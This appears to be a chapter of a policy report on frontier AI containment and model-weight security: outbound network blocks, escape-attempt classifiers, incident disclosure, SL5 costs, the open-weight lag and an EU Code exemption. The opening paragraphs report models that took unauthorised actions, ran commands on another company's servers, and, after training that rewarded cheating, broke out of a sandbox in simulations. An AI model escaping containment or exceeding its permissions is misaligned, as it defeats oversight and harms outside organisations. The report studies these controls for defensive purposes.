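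Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Engineers have to open the connections a task needs, so a forgotten setting is more likely to break a test than to expose an outside company. The block also makes self-exfiltration harder.

Someone must also be able to stop a test quickly. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule would have been most useful on 27 June, when the staff who saw the alert let the test continue.

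These controls have a drawback, since some evaluations need internet access to be realistic. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 that access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions. Researchers also warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that companies cannot rely on containment alone. Anthropic tested one cause of breakouts by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Containment therefore also involves fixing training environments that reward cheating.

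When containment fails, the provider should promptly tell everyone affected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but that was nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on Monday. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents, so they spent the weekend unaware of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about.

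The Code's five-day deadline would not have protected the victims, because it covers only reports to officials. A provider also shouldn't wait until it understands the whole incident before contacting victims. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about some credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems. That exchange helped both companies realise they were investigating the same attack.

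## Is strong protection of weights worth its cost?

At SL5, the top of RAND's scale, a model's weights would sit on an isolated network in a shielded building, and hardly anyone could go near them. The argument for paying for security of that kind has five premises:

1. Some frontier models can help people do grave harm, or can give a state a decisive advantage.
2. Anyone who holds the weights of such a model has escaped its provider's safeguards for good.
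3. Capable attackers want the weights.
4. Security that companies can realistically achieve would make those attackers much less likely to succeed.
5. That benefit is greater than the cost.

Sella Nevo defends a version of this argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo, who helped devise RAND's scale, wants the US government to lead a national effort on secure hardware, software, staffing and buildings. He thinks companies will spend too little on their own, partly because they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

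The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance, as a way to fund protection that no single company could justify paying for. Nevo is a senior author of that paper too, but the experts set the ranking.

### What a thief gains

The strongest evidence that frontier models are dangerous comes from hacking, as Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face showed. Defenders can use the same models, so the harm and the benefit may cancel out in the long run. But Anthropic's partners spent about two months finding their first 10,000 serious flaws and then had to repair them, and a thief with a copy of the model could have been looking for the same flaws all that time.

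It is harder to show that a stolen model would give a state a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. But a state that stole the best American model would only match the United States. To get ahead, it would need more chips to run the model, fewer scruples about using it, or the skill to build a better model with it.

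Losing the safeguards matters even though jailbreaks sometimes work, because a jailbreak takes effort and may soon stop working, whereas a thief has to remove the safeguards only once.

Another objection to the claim that attackers want the weights is that rivals can get much of a model's value through distillation, without a risky break-in. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. A company that already distils might therefore gain only those few months from a theft. An intelligence service has a stronger motive to steal the weights. A weaker model answers hacking requests sent to Claude Fable 5, so a distiller never sees the skills a spy cares about most, but the stolen weights would include them in full.

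### How long the lead would last

A thief's advantage over the public ends when anyone can download an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how soon that happens by matching each open-weight model with the first public closed model that had scored as well on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

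Others have used different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own general index. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skill with short tasks and simulated networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry used an index of cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
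|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days, or about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag in hacking matters more here than their general lag, and it is longer, though it has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 recently made.

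A thief's lead could also be longer than the public lag because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If an open model takes six or seven months from the announcement to catch up, someone who copied the weights on the first day of staff use would have a lead of about eight months.

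A thief could do a lot of hacking in that time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, doing so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The same gap opens with every new round of fixes, so a thief with a better model could repeat the attack many times in three months. Intruders can also stay inside a network after their model has lost its advantage.

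A lead of a few months may do less to protect against biological weapons than against other threats. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences against it would take years to build. If he is right, keeping the weights secure for six months would delay the danger but give defenders far too little time. The delay would help much more if developers also kept later open models from being able to help weaponise viruses.

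Chinese companies have so far held back very little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai decided to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, or if American companies stopped distillation, the lag would probably grow and a stolen copy would keep its value for longer.

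The lag does not affect the danger of sabotage, which Nevo's plan also covers. A hidden backdoor in a model that an army relies on is just as dangerous when the public can download an equally capable model.

### Would achievable security make enough difference?

Nevo accepts that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top state's highest-priority operations.

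Security can still be worthwhile if it stops everything except the leading states' strongest operations. Those states can run only a few such operations a year, so a company that can withstand the ordinary ones forces a state to choose between stealing its model and going after another target. Strong security also keeps out criminals, who are more likely than a spy agency to use a stolen model for ransomware or sell copies of it.

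Any estimate of how much stronger security would lower the chance of theft is a guess, particularly above SL3. The claim that it would lower the chance at all is well supported for SL3 against criminals and plausible for SL4 against most spies. For SL5 it is closer to a hope, which is partly why Nevo wants to build small test facilities before large ones.

### The price of secrecy

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public and private bodies would run them jointly, as with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

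Suppose that one such facility costs $30 billion and lasts ten years, or $3 billion a year, and that its rules slow a $20 billion-a-year research programme by 5 percent, which costs another $1 billion a year. If the facility lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 20 to 10 percent, it is worth the total of $4 billion a year only if a theft would do at least $40 billion of harm. These figures are invented, but a company and the public could reach different answers in a case like this, because the company would still have its model after a theft and might lose far less than $40 billion, while the public could lose more. If an equal model were about to become downloadable anyway, though, only the harm done before then should count.

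The 5 percent figure needs evidence most. Under strict security, fewer people can access the model, new code waits for approval, and repairs wait for someone with clearance. Nevo's answer is "optionality", which means developing the tools now and switching them on only if models become important enough to national security. Developing them needn't slow anyone down today. His test facilities would run models but not train them from scratch, and could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

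The weakness of this plan is that somebody has to decide when to switch the tools on. Competition already discourages companies from spending on security, and it will be at least as fierce when one of them has an extraordinary model. If each company can choose not to use the tools, they could go unused when they matter most, so the government would probably have to set the conditions for switching them on in advance.

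Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find a model's faults. The *Code of Practice* can give evaluators access to a model's internal activity, and some safety research, including part of AISI's work, needs the weights themselves. A company could let evaluators work inside the secure building, but they would need vetting, and whoever controls the vetting could keep out the most troublesome critics.

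The most serious drawback of strong protection may be political. If only a few companies and officials know what the best models can do, they gain power that nobody else can check, and government-owned facilities would move some of that power from companies to the state. But weak security is a poor remedy, because a theft gives the model to spies or criminals rather than the public. It would be better to make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do, which doesn't require giving anyone the weights. Legislators and voters would then know that such models exist, though this wouldn't help a competitor who wants an equally good one.

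SL3 therefore seems easy to justify for any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, since criminals could do great damage within three months. SL4 is probably worth its cost for the most dangerous models, especially before launch, when a thief's lead would be longest. Running ordinary commercial models at SL5 probably isn't worth it while similar models become downloadable so soon. Developing secure chips and a small test facility makes more sense, because both take years and that lag may grow.

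### The case for open weights

Many companies think too much control over weights is a greater danger than too little. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) argues that a start-up or university should be able to build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices. Customers who hold the weights can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The letter also argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Outsiders who can examine a model can find its weaknesses and help to fix them.

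The letter concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. In response, it proposes giving defenders models as capable as the attackers' and avoiding "premature restrictions".

Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories to a letter that opposes bans on publishing model weights. Many of them sell chips, computing or products that benefit from free models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep their best models closed. These positions are consistent because the letter doesn't ask companies to leave their own weights unprotected. A government could agree with the whole letter and still pay for Nevo's plan.

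Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of how people use open models. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, writes that these people could not have rented such tools, and that the whole point is that they own them.

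Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He says banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wants chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, goes further, saying in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

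Part of this disagreement is factual. The letter's signatories expect wide access to help defenders, and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Amodei thinks attackers may well gain more than defenders, especially in biology, and wants models tested before release to settle the question. Tests can show what a model can do but not how quickly hospitals install patches, so researchers would have to measure that too. The answer could easily differ between hacking and biology.

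The remaining disagreement is about values, since two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether cheap AI that no company can take away justifies a small risk of a pandemic. Someone who most fears control by a few companies or one government will tolerate more misuse than someone who most fears a terrorist with a virus. For Krikorian, owning the model is part of what makes it good, whatever the lag turns out to be.

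### Should weaker models be exempt?

The EU's Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of one that anyone can download. The logic is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than a free one, so the provider should spend its money protecting something else.

That works for a model that is worse at everything. But a company might train a model for drug research that writes poor code and scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests, yet is better at designing dangerous viruses than any model the public can download. If "inferior" means inferior overall, the company can ignore the security commitment, and a bioterrorist who steals the weights gains a capability he couldn't have downloaded. If it means inferior in every respect, the company has to protect the model, but so does a company whose weak model is better only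 at something harmless, such as writing Welsh poetry.

Real models' abilities are also uneven across fields, though less dramatically. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, used the same base model, and Z.ai attributed every gain to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A provider can improve a model considerably in one field without training a new base model, so a reasonable exemption might become dangerous within two months.

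The choice of reading could matter a lot for Claude Fable 5, which scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index Raschka used. If a general score were the test, the Code would no longer require Anthropic to protect Fable 5's weights, even though Mythos 5 has the same weights and Anthropic offers its hacking skills only to vetted organisations. The score also may not reflect what a thief would get. Mozilla notes that a related index scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with another model answering some requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's measurements and may have closed the gap in hacking, but its general score isn't enough to show that.

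The Code contains the basis for a better rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a recital under which signatories should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. That favours comparing models on the abilities that make theft dangerous rather than on unrelated ones such as writing poetry. Elsewhere in the Chapter, a provider that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one must compare their general scores and their scores specific to each risk, with a margin for error. The exemption should likewise be available only after a provider shows, for each serious risk, that a thief could already download something at least as dangerous.

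Even then, dropping the whole commitment goes too far. A model not worth stealing may still answer questions for millions of people, and an intruder could tamper with it. The Code already lets providers increase security in stages as a model becomes more capable, so a weaker model could have cheaper protection instead of none.
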